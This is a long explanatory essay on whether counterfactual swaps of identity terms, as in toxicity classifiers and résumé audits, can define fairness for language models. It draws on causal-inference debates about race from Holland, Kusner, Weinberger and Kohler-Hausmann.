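# Can counterfactual swaps of social identity in text specify fairness norms for language models?

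## What a swap test is and what it would have to settle

A swap test checks a language model for bias by comparing its outputs on two texts that differ only in a word, phrase or name that marks a social group. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran one on a classifier that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, although both sentences are harmless.

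Almost anyone would call that a fault, but it is less clear what makes it one. A developer who wants a model to treat people fairly needs a fairness norm, meaning a statement of which differences in treatment are wrong, definite enough to judge the model's output by. Swaps might *specify* that norm, so that a fair model is simply one whose output stays the same when identities are swapped. Or the norm might have to come from law, ethics or the developer's own policy, and swaps would only help people *detect* violations of it.

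### Terms, pairs and the gap

An identity term is a word, phrase or name that marks or suggests membership of a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Lakisha". Replacing one identity term in a text with another produces a swapped copy, and the original and the copy form a counterfactual pair. Some testers write templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE" and fill the slots by machine. This gives them full control over the rest of the sentence but produces prose that nobody would write. Others replace the terms in real text. Garg and colleagues did both, using a list of 50 terms on templates and on comments from an internet forum.

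The classifier was a neural network trained on Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared relatively often in the toxic comments, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

To state what they wanted instead, write $f(x)$ for the score of a text $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ for the set of copies that the swaps produce from it. The classifier is fair, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

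$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every copy } x' \in \Phi(x).$$

In words, no swap in any text may change the score by more than $\varepsilon$. When the copies are made by exchanging terms on a fixed list, Garg and colleagues call this property *counterfactual token fairness*, where a token is roughly a word. The name adapts Kusner and colleagues' "counterfactual fairness", which concerns a change to a person's attribute rather than to a word. A text with no listed term has no copies, so the test does not cover it.

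Most classifiers will fail, so it helps to know by how much. The gap for a single text is the average distance between its score and the scores of its copies:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The gap for a dataset is the average of these figures over all the texts that have copies. The same classifier scored "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46, the Jewish version at 0.28 and the Christian version at 0.04. If those three and "straight" are the only substitutes for "gay", the distances from "Some people are gay" are 0.96 for the straight version, 0.52 for the Muslim, 0.70 for the Jewish and 0.94 for the Christian, which average to a gap of 0.78. With the same five sentences, the gap for "Some people are straight" is 0.42.

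A classifier can fail the definition and still have a small gap, because a single bad pair is enough to fail the definition, while the gap is an average over all pairs. Across the short, non-toxic forum comments, the classifier that separated "gay" from "straight" by 0.96 had an average gap of only 0.14. The formula also takes absolute values, so the gap doesn't show which group was treated worse. A classifier that rated every sentence 0.9 toxic would have a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't mean that the scores are right.

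### The résumé audit

Economists used name swaps to study discrimination long before anyone tested language models this way. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but did not strike many people as Black.

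Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, a ratio of 1.50. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of work experience. A better résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent, but the rate for Black names only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

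Earlier audits had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews. Two actors always differ in ways that can't be matched, and they knew the purpose of the study, which may have affected their behaviour. Paper résumés removed both problems but left a deeper one. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) says that all such research asks what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Researchers therefore assign the signal of race at random and compare averages. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this with names on résumés, and no employer in their study saw the same résumé under two names.

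That obstacle doesn't arise with a language model, because a tester can submit the same résumé in two fresh sessions, changing only the name, and read both answers. The test is also easy to run at scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) put 24,024 Black–White résumé pairs through each model it tested.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that many researchers regard audits of this type as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. They connect the design to a 2020 US Supreme Court decision, which explained that the way to test whether an employer acted "because of" sex is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A swap test seems to carry out that instruction in software. But a name may not be the "one thing" that matters, and Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that they had assigned names, not race.

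### What a swap can reach

American law already barred employers from preferring White applicants when the résumés went out, so the audit did not need its own definition of fair hiring. But the moral and legal idea of discrimination covers more than swapping names can show.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of the trait itself, as when an employer who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman. The employer may not be aware of doing this, since the bias can be unconscious.

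Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice doesn't refer to a trait but disadvantages people who have it more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who dismisses everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, and so dismisses more women than men. Philosophers disagree about whether indirect discrimination is discrimination in the full sense or something else that the law has good reason to forbid.

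A model that screened staff by the height rule would pass a test that swaps "she" for "he", because the height in the file stays the same. To catch the rule, someone has to compare outcomes for actual women and men.

Group fairness measures do that counting. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. Equality of odds compares error rates: a toxicity classifier should flag the same share of toxic comments, and pass the same share of harmless ones, whichever group a comment mentions. Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing for every group, so that about 80 per cent of comments scored 0.8 are toxic whether they mention Muslims or Christians. All of these measures need a large body of cases, and the last two also need trustworthy labels, while a swap test needs neither. The two approaches can disagree completely, as Garg and colleagues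 show with a case in which two identity terms never appear in the same contexts in the data. A classifier could be right about every real comment, and so satisfy equality of odds, while getting every swapped copy wrong. Or it could pass the swap test by scoring each pair identically, yet be right only in the contexts where one of the terms occurs.

### Detecting, specifying, training

Bertrand and Mullainathan used swaps to detect discrimination. A test used for detection can match the norm fairly loosely, because a person can review a flagged pair and decide that it was a false alarm. Garg and colleagues describe a change in score as "an indicator of a potential problem".

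Other work uses the swap to define fairness itself. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino et al., 2025) defines a fair model as one whose output is the same for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) measures the distance between a model's predictions for a record and for its counterfactual, and equates a distance of zero with "perfect counterfactual fairness". Under definitions like these, the test cannot raise a false alarm, because any change in output makes the model unfair and there is no further standard by which to overrule the result.

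A tester can build a swap comparison in more than one way. The activation-steering study used two sets of counterfactuals. In the first, the researchers flipped the sensitive attribute and left the rest of the record unchanged. In the second, they also had a language model change whatever else it judged the attribute to affect. A predictor could score zero on the first set but not on the second, and treating a score of zero as fair gives no way to choose between them.

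Developers can also use the swap in training, by penalising a model for each difference in how it treats a text and its swapped copy. Errors in the pairs matter most here. A human reviewer can dismiss a detector's false alarm, but nobody checks each pair during training, so the model learns to treat two texts alike even when they may have deserved different answers.

In practice, people switch between these uses. Parziale and colleagues define fairness as unchanged output, which is a specification. But they also say that no universally valid procedure exists for labelling an output fair or unfair, and they leave the final judgement to the human tester, so the tool they built around the definition is a detector.

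### Four things to fill in

The rule "the output must not change under a swap" is incomplete. Anyone who applies it to a model has to decide which terms to swap, in which contexts to swap them, which features of the output must match, and how much difference to tolerate.

A swap test has to specify which terms can be exchanged. One substitution that Garg and colleagues mention is "American" for "Asian", although millions of people are both. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) had a language model rewrite social media posts, which produced 15,175 counterfactual posts when the model chose the replacement group itself and 21,562 when it used a predefined list. When the model chose, it could swap education level, profession and political affiliation as well as race and gender. A tester who includes professions has already decided that a model may not respond differently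 to a remark about bankers than to one about nurses. It is also unclear how much of a sentence should change along with the term. Garg and colleagues pair "Christians go to church" with "Jews go to temple", which takes two replacements, whereas a program that replaced only the identity term would produce "Jews go to church".

A swap test would have to settle which contexts to cover, since the formal definition includes every text but no tester uses them all. Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on inputs of at most ten tokens, where a swap is more likely to make sense. They concentrated on non-toxic comments because some pairs ought to get different scores ("That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight"). For a general-purpose model, the context includes the task. Parziale and colleagues swapped nationalities in prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.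 By their measure, it failed on 40 per cent of the pairs when answering questions and 99 per cent when detecting toxicity. Even the wording of a prompt can matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which model-written hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern was idiosyncratic and sensitive to the prompt.

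A swap test would have to settle which features of the output to compare. A toxicity classifier produces a single number, but two chatbot answers can make the same recommendation and still differ in warmth, length or detail. Parziale and colleagues tried to reduce the comparison to a similarity score, and tested three ways of computing it on the same answers to 10,858 pairs. Each method used the same cut-off, failing a pair if its two answers scored below 0.9. With latent semantic analysis, a technique based on which words occur together, GPT-4o mini failed on 75 per cent of the pairs. With a measure that uses BERT, a neural network that turns text into vectors, the failure rate never exceeded 6.32 per cent.

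Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most "fairness bugs". This reasoning seems backwards. The count shows which measure is more sensitive, but we would already need to know which answers were unfair to judge whether the extra sensitivity was useful. They acknowledge that two different answers may both be appropriate.

The form of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who gave models hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, but switching between rating and ranking the applicants produced effects comparable to the demographic ones.

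**How much difference.** Zero tolerance will not work for a model that picks its words partly at random, because it can answer the very same prompt in two different ways. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation for generative models, recommends paired prompts with controlled random seeds, so that testers do not mistake noise for an effect of group membership. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) handles the noise by comparing batches of answers. If $A$ and $B$ are the batches for two groups and $T$ is some measure of the difference between them, the model is fair when

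$$\mathbb{E}[T(A, B)] \le \varepsilon,$$

that is, when the expected difference stays within the tolerance. The user still has to pick both $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

The choice of cut-off can change whether a model passes. Parziale and colleagues justify 0.9 by saying that fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality, but their worked example uses 0.7. On the question-answering task, the median similarity between GPT-4o mini's paired answers was 0.825, so the model would pass on more than half of the pairs at 0.7, but it fails on 71 per cent of them at 0.9. A hospital might want the stricter cut-off and a film recommendation service the looser one, but their reasons would depend on how much a worse answer harms the person who gets it, which a similarity score does not measure.

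## Say whether the swap changes a person, a perception or a word

If a tester swaps Emily for Lakisha, sees a lower score and reports that the model "treats Black applicants worse", the tester has turned a result about two names into a claim about people. The statistician Paul Holland gave a reason to distrust that step in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He argued that a person's race cannot be a cause in the sense that experiments rely on. If he was right, no experiment has measured the effect of a person's race, and a swap test must measure something else.

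### Holland's argument

Holland starts with units, which are whatever a treatment can act on: patients, plots of land, schoolchildren. Suppose a pupil $u$ can take either a new arithmetic course, $t$, or the standard one, $c$. The pupil then has two potential test scores, $Y_t(u)$ after the new course and $Y_c(u)$ after the standard one, and the causal effect of the new course on that pupil is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

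Nobody can observe both scores, because the pupil takes only one of the courses. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. But the difference between the scores still has a definite meaning, since the pupil could have taken either course.

He holds every cause to the same requirement, that each unit could be exposed to it or to its alternative. The experiment may be unaffordable or unethical, but it must be possible in principle.

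Holland thinks race does not meet this condition because it is an attribute, something a unit has rather than something that happens to it. For two races $a$ and $b$, researchers can record $Y_a(u)$ for people of race $a$ and $Y_b(u)$ for people of race $b$, but no person has both values, so $Y_a(u) - Y_b(u)$ is undefined for everybody. The pupil also has only one observed score, but could have taken the other course and remained the same pupil, whereas Holland thinks a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit".

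Holland illustrates the point with three explanations of a woman's good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, since she might have gone without coaching. "Because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men on the exam, which is an association between sex and exam results. "Because she studied" falls between the two, and Holland leaves it unresolved. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but then not studying would be something done to her rather than her own choice. Holland and Donald Rubin, whose model of causation he was using, summed up the restriction as "no causation without manipulation".

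Even someone who ignores all this and treats race as a treatment that people receive at birth will have trouble deciding what to adjust for. Researchers normally adjust for facts settled before a treatment but not for later ones, which the treatment may have produced. Almost everything in an applicant's file comes after birth, including schools, grades, addresses and jobs. Comparing Black and White applicants with equal grades may therefore remove part of the effect under study, but making no adjustment means comparing people who differ in dozens of ways. *Does Race have Confounders?* (Loux and Wankum, 2026) shows that analysts can bias their estimates by mistaking such later facts for confounders, which are common causes of the treatment and the outcome.

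Holland did not want researchers to drop race from their data. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, argued that it helps them understand the effects of real treatments, because a treatment may work differently for different groups. The quantity of interest is then

$$E[Y_t - Y_c \mid A = a] - E[Y_t - Y_c \mid A = b],$$

where $A$ is race and $E$ is an average over people. Both terms are effects of the treatment $t$, and race only sorts people into groups. Holland's illustration used tests that their makers had designed to shift the scores of Black and White examinees. Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987), in *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, describe a study of this kind. They built some test forms to maximise the gap between the two groups' average scores and others to minimise it, then gave them to random samples of examinees alongside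 ordinary forms. Anyone in the study could have received any form, so the form counts as a treatment by Holland's standard.

The résumé audit included a comparison with the same structure. A stronger résumé helped applicants with White names more than applicants with Black names. Someone testing a language model could copy the design by adding a reference letter to each file and checking whether it raises the score equally under both names.

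### Which change do we mean?

Some critics think that Holland mistook a practical limit for a conceptual one. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) counts among them the economist James Heckman and the philosopher Clark Glymour (in 1986, and in a joint paper by two Glymours in 2014). On their view, physical, logistical or ethical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause, so a researcher can define the effect of race by imagining an intervention that sets race to another value. Glymour also appealed to ordinary speech. In a comment on Holland's article, which the blog post *Causation and Manipulation IV* reproduces, he pointed out that people often understand each other well enough while talking in ways that a philosophical analysis does not fit. "She lost the job because of her race" is an example.

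The charge is a little unfair to Holland, who had written "in principle" into his rule for this reason. But he gave little help in deciding what is possible in principle, and *Causal Agnosticism about Race* notes that he never specified what "manipulable" means. Others then stretched the rule. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, Elwert complains about population scientists who cite Holland to argue that marriage and divorce cannot be causes because no experimenter controls who marries.

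*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) reconstructs the argument as starting from the premise that race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been of another race. The question "what if she had been White?" then has no substantive answer, which leaves the effect of race undefined, and the argument concludes that race is not a cause. Marcellesi thinks Holland's own example shows that this last step fails. Holland classed a child's achievement in primary school as an attribute, yet it plainly affects which secondary schools will admit the child. Some causes may lie outside Holland's framework.

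Marcellesi also denies that race is a necessary property in the relevant sense, and he describes an experiment to make the point. Thirty days after conception, scientists randomly assign embryos their biological characteristics by genetic engineering, and their social surroundings by moving them between mothers. The experiment would be monstrous and is beyond present technology, but it seems to break no law of logic or nature. (Someone who thinks that race depends on ancestry could reply that it would not change anyone's race.)

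Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that even if we could make sense of someone living a whole life as a member of another race, imagining that life would answer the wrong question. A woman whom an employer turned down last week isn't asking whether she would have got the job after such a life, in which she might never have applied. Weinberger thinks the problem is whether her race can vary independently of her other characteristics, not whether she would remain the same person. He also sees too many candidate interventions, whereas Holland saw none. An experimenter might change someone's appearance, how other people see them, or whether their society has racial disparities at all, and these experiments would have different results.

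Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, draws a similar lesson. When nobody can manipulate a property, he suggests, causal claims about it are often unclear, and a claim about some more specific variable usually captures better what the speaker meant. This seems the most useful thing to keep from Holland. Whether race is "really" a cause is open to dispute, but anyone who reports an effect of race still owes an account of what changed, what stayed fixed and who was responding. (Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, has a separate objection, about what race is and why discrimination is wrong, which she says would stand even if manipulation were easy.)

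### Perceptions, parts and signals

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, define the change as one in the decision-maker's perception of the applicant. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. The applicant's schooling and job history come before the employer forms that belief, so the analyst can hold them constant. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, remarks that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on which facts came before the treatment and which came after.

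The approach needs an identifiable decision-maker. Greiner concedes that it does not suit a question about the effect of gender on salaries across a whole country, or of a candidate's race on an election. Marcellesi raises the same problem for wages, asking whose perception causes an average pay gap that many employers produce together. He also asks what an employer is perceiving. An employer who goes only by skin colour will underpay some people outside the racial group and will not underpay some people inside it, and Marcellesi doubts that this is racial discrimination.

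Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what a perception of race includes, a problem that matters more for name swaps. Studies have found that distinctively Black names lead readers to form beliefs about the person's social class and criminal record. For example, a prosecutor might read a file and come to see the arrested person as Black and poor. A study of the effect of perceiving race should let the belief about poverty vary with race if it is part of that perception, and hold it constant if it is separate. Researchers often hold it constant even when they seem to regard it as part of what the prosecutor perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think these researchers are applying an unstated view about which differences in treatment would be discriminatory.

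Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which can be changed. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name. The other measures the effect of an element that varies within a single group, for example by comparing Black residents of different neighbourhoods.

Each study of this kind has a clear treatment, but how the treatment relates to race is less clear. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), a generally sympathetic response to an early version of the idea, suggests that such studies manipulate only the conditions in which people encounter race, not race itself or its elements. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, objects that a name on a résumé stands in for race and is not part of it. He adds that the metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks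 was never meant to explain which sticks belong in the bundle or how they fit together. A tester with separate results for names, neighbourhoods and ways of speaking would therefore not know how to combine them into an effect of race.

Weinberger's own account starts from the fact that readers infer race from names. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to fictitious applicants at random, so the names carried no information about them. The employers didn't know this and read the names as they always had. Weinberger calls this a signal manipulation, and it works only while the reader trusts the usual connection between names and race. An employer who knew the names were random would have had no reason to infer anything from "Lakisha".

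This fits the audit better than the alternatives. It explains why the researchers dropped names that few people recognised as Black. It also lets them say that race affected the callbacks without knowing how many people sat on each hiring committee. But Weinberger holds that whether something counts as a signal *for race* depends partly on sociology and partly on norms about discrimination, so the question is not only one of cause and effect. For example, a postcode can reveal a lot about race, but a lender may have other reasons for using it.

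### When the decision-maker is a language model

Several of these difficulties don't arise with a language model. In Holland's terms, the unit is the model in a fixed state together with the rest of the prompt, and the treatments are the two versions of the text. The model can receive either version, so the effect of the edit is well defined.

Comparing answers from fresh sessions still rests on two assumptions, which Holland illustrates with a person who flicks a light switch and concludes that the switch turned on the light. The conclusion is reasonable if the light does not flicker by itself (temporal stability) and earlier flicks leave no trace (causal transience). Employers easily violate these assumptions, since someone who has just read Emily's résumé will recognise it under Lakisha's name. A model with the same weights and settings will not recognise it in a fresh session. The assumptions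 can still fail if the provider updates the model between the two runs, or if a memory feature carries the first résumé into the second session. A model that picks its words partly at random can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to compare batches of answers.

The timing problem mostly goes away too, since the other facts in the prompt are already fixed when the tester changes the name, and the name cannot have influenced them. The problem returns when a model works in stages, such as summarising a résumé and then scoring its own summary. A tester who swaps the name at the scoring stage but reuses the same summary will miss any bias that entered during summarising, just as an analyst who adjusts for grades can miss bias at school.

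Garg and colleagues rely on this advantage. They acknowledge the worry that nobody can sensibly change a person's race along with everything that goes with it, and reply that they change only identity tokens in text, "rather than the actual identities of individuals". This answers Holland because "gay" and "straight" are strings of letters, and either can go into the sentence.

On this reply, the scores of 0.98 and 0.02 measure only how one word changes one classifier's output in one sentence. To show that the classifier treats gay people worse than straight people, a tester would also need to know who writes comments containing the word, how often, and what a website does with a comment that scores 0.98. If moderators delete it, and gay users mention their sexuality more often than straight users do, the classifier would lead moderators to silence gay users more. This is plausible, but the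 evidence for it would have to come from the website, not the swap.

Claims about what the model perceives also need more than the swap. A name only suggests a group, whereas the word "gay" states one outright, and a model can pick up the suggestion only if its training text connected that name with a group. Swapping names in a test prompt leaves the learned connection in place, so Weinberger's condition for a signal manipulation can hold for a model as it does for an employer. But if a model scores a résumé three points lower under "Lakisha Washington" than under "Emily Walsh", a tester can't tell from the scores whether the model associated the name with race, with social class, or with the kinds of document the name tended to appear in. Trying other names that suggest the same race and a different class would help to separate these explanations, though Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask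 why class should be held apart from race.

### A counterfactual about people

Counterfactual fairness in its original sense does concern people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let $A$ be the group, $X$ the other facts that a predictor can observe, and $U$ the background factors that nobody observes and that group membership does not influence. Take a person with $X = x$ and $A = a$, and let $q_g(y \mid x, a)$ be the probability that the predictor would give the output $y$ if this person belonged to group $g$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every such person, every other group $a'$ and every possible output $y$,

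$$q_{a'}(y \mid x, a) = q_a(y \mid x, a).$$

Kusner and colleagues find these probabilities by changing the person's group inside a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each observed fact depends on the others and on the background factors. They first infer the background factors from what is known about the person (abduction). They then set the group to $a'$ (action). Finally, they use the equations to work out everything that follows, including the new values of $X$ and the new prediction (prediction).

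A token swap has no equivalent of the last step, since it changes the group word and leaves the rest of the text alone. Kusner and colleagues give an example in which this matters. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group, even though its formula doesn't include race.

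A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, makes the contrast clearer. Let $U$ be a driver's aggressiveness, let $A$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let the driver's taste for red cars be $X = U + A$. A driver outside the group with $U = 3$ has $X = 3$. For this driver, we can compare a price based on $X$ alone with one based on $X - A$.

| Price formula | Actual price | Change only the recorded group | Change the group and its effects |
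|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| $X - A$ | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The formula that ignores race passes a token swap, in which the tester changes only the recorded group, but fails Kusner and colleagues' test of counterfactual fairness. The formula that uses race to correct for the taste in cars fails the token swap but passes their test. So a token swap is not a weaker version of counterfactual fairness, since a predictor can fail the swap and still be counterfactually fair.

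The same thing can happen with text. In an invented example, a model scores school essays that each open with a line naming the writer's group, A or B. The model ignores that line but deducts 5 points for a dialect. In each group, 60 per cent of people tend to pick up the speech around them, but the dialect is spoken only around members of group A. A writer from group A submits an essay in the dialect and gets 75 points instead of 80.

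A tester who changes "A" to "B" in the opening line gets 75 again, so the token gap is 0. Under Kusner and colleagues' procedure, the tester first infers from the dialect that this writer has the tendency to pick up local speech. The tester then places her in group B, where the same tendency would have led her to write without the dialect. Her essay would have scored 80, so the counterfactual gap is 5. For a writer from group B who gets 80, the tester cannot infer whether he has the tendency. His counterfactual score is therefore 75 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, which is why the definition compares probabilities rather than single scores.

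The two tests would agree if nothing else in a text depended on the writer's group. Garg and colleagues say that their measure implicitly assumes a simple causal model of how text is generated. The swap would be justified under a model in which the identity term can change while every other word stays the same. That is true by construction for a sentence from a template. It is much less plausible for an essay or a cover letter, where group membership may have influenced the vocabulary, the examples and the address at the top.

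But the fuller test has no well-defined edit. Holland thought it meaningless to set a person's group to another value, and Kusner and colleagues can do it only because they assume a causal model in advance. They acknowledge that specifying the model's equations is a strong assumption. With the essay, someone has to decide what this writer would have written as a member of group B, and there is no text to check the answer against. The activation-steering study used a language model for this, so the resulting records depend on that model's associations with the groups, which may be stereotypes.

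### Which routes are fair

Kusner and colleagues' definition can also seem too demanding, because it treats every effect of group membership on a prediction as unfair. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only facts that group membership does not influence, but a real applicant's file may contain very few of them. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that would let a predictor use some of the other facts.

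These path-specific versions divide the total effect into routes. Weinberger uses a diagram in which race can affect hiring by two routes. Past discrimination may have denied an applicant the chance to gain qualifications, and the employer may respond directly to the applicant's race. A test for discrimination by this employer should measure only the direct route, with qualifications held fixed. The route through qualifications might also be relevant to a different question, such as whether a university should correct for unequal schooling.

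In the essay example, this choice can change the score considerably. Suppose group A's schools also have poor libraries, and the writer's essay lost another 4 points for thin evidence. In group B, she would have avoided both losses and scored 84.

| Routes judged unfair | Comparison score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 0 |
| Poor libraries only | 79 | 4 |
| Dialect only | 80 | 5 |
| Both | 84 | 9 |

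The essay, the scorer and the causal model are the same in every row. A biology teacher might call the dialect penalty unfair and the penalty for thin evidence fair, since evidence is part of what the essay is meant to show. Someone awarding scholarships for academic promise might want to remove both penalties. An examiner of formal written English might keep both, though many people would disagree.

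*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023) gives the example of a Black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7 who gets no callback. Suppose grades reflect both what students know and how schools treat them because of race, and only knowledge is a fair influence. Then he should be compared with a White student who knows as much, whose average might be 3.9, rather than with a White student who also has 3.7. To find the right comparison, an analyst has to know the causal structure and decide which parts of it are fair.

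Uncertainty about the causal structure is partly a technical problem. Mossé and colleagues point to methods that protect against discrimination when analysts are unsure which causal model is correct, but those methods do not determine which causal routes are fair. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), the path-specific approach is appealing because it includes indirect effects and so avoids treating race as a surface trait. A later essay, also in Phenomenal World (2020), argues that even the line between direct and indirect effects is ambiguous until researchers have said what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong.

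Using a token swap also means choosing which routes to count. The swap measures only the direct route from the group word to the output, so bias that travels through dialect, schooling or address scores zero. That is harmless if the tester only wants to know whether the word matters. But a developer who declares a model fair whenever its output stays the same after the swap is treating all the other routes as fair, perhaps without having considered them.

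## Say why the difference would be wrong

A tester who knows exactly what a swap changed, and has found that it lowered a score, still needs a reason to call the difference wrong. Many lawyers and social scientists would say the causal finding is reason enough, because they define racial discrimination as treating someone worse than if that person had been of another race. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, thinks this view is mistaken about both race and discrimination.

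She denies that changing what a decision-maker sees, as the résumé audit did, measures the effect of race alone. Holland's objection, unlike hers, is about manipulation.

### Race and its signs

Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On the usual view, an employer discriminates against an applicant by race if the applicant would have done better as a member of another race, with everything else unchanged.
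2. To test for this, a researcher needs two applicants who are identical except for race.
3. But racial categories consist of social practices and meanings, which affect both what people have and how others understand it.
4. So two applicants of different races can be identical in every other way only if "race" refers to nothing more than its signs, such as skin colour or a name.
5. A sign without its social meaning is like a freckle. Disfavouring people for it may be irrational or mean, but it isn't what anyone means by racial discrimination.
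6. To call an act discriminatory is to say that it draws on the meaning of a social category and is wrong for doing so. This takes knowledge of the category and a moral view about how people should treat its members.
7. So even if the applicant really would have done better as a member of another race, that fact alone does not show discrimination.

The third step is constructivism about race, the view that social practices, not biology, created the racial categories. In the United States, those practices include slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools. Kohler-Hausmann compares race with nationality. To isolate the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay, someone would have to hold constant a country's history, institutions, culture and language, which would leave nothing to vary.

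The sixth step relies on what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept. Thick concepts such as "chivalry" or "cruelty" both describe and evaluate, whereas thin ones such as "bad" only evaluate. Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could establish that people stop stepping aside once the cape and stick are gone, but she might still think the custom was a sensible way to share a narrow pavement. She would have to learn what being a Royal means there to see that the custom debases non-Royals.

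The main example comes from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. Suppose the shopkeeper would have charged Murphy without the make-up, in the same clothes and with the same manner. Most people would call this discrimination, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks the counterfactual is not what makes it so. If the shopkeeper gave free newspapers only to people without freckles, the same kind of counterfactual would be true of every freckled customer, but the shopkeeper would just be eccentric. In Murphy's case, we also know what it means to be Black or White in America.

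The freckles example shows that a true counterfactual is not enough for discrimination. It doesn't show that discrimination can occur without one, since nobody would accuse a shopkeeper who gave everyone a free newspaper. For that, Kohler-Hausmann uses a different example, an imagined state nursery programme that admits only children who have never worn pink. She argues that we could call this rule gender-neutral only if gender were purely a matter of biology. A model that applied the rule would pass a swap of "girl" for "boy", as would a model that applied the height rule. Lawyers would usually class the height rule as indirect discrimination, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks the usual line between direct and indirect discrimination makes no sense once we accept that things like clothing help to make up the category of gender.

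Someone who rejects constructivism could still accept her conclusion. She doubts this because she thinks a purely biological view of race cannot explain why the state should police racial preferences but not preferences about bunions (another of her examples). But a critic could reply that the history of slavery and segregation explains why racial discrimination is so serious, whether or not that history is part of what race *is*. Her conclusion seems to rest mainly on the claim that discrimination is a thick concept, which doesn't depend on a particular theory of race.

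### Two diplomas and two skirts

This difficulty arises in practice when a researcher tries to write two equivalent applications. If both résumés list a high-school diploma, an employer may still infer different schooling, because segregation and neglect have left many American cities with large differences between the schools in Black and White neighbourhoods. If both diplomas come from a well-known, mostly White school, the Black applicant is a less typical graduate, and some employers may make assumptions about how he or she got in. Some cities have hardly any integrated schools, which might otherwise seem the neutral choice. Adding an aptitude test would not help much either, because scores partly reflect the environments in which people grew up.

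Kohler-Hausmann argues that researchers can still make a reasoned choice and defend it, but the defence has to draw on what they know about society and what they think is fair.

She makes the same point about sex with two applicants, a man and a woman, who have identical résumés and wear identical skirts. A skirt means something different on a man, and everyone involved knows it. If the man gets fewer job offers, whether the employers discriminated depends on whether they may fairly expect men and women to dress differently at work, and making the clothes identical does not settle that.

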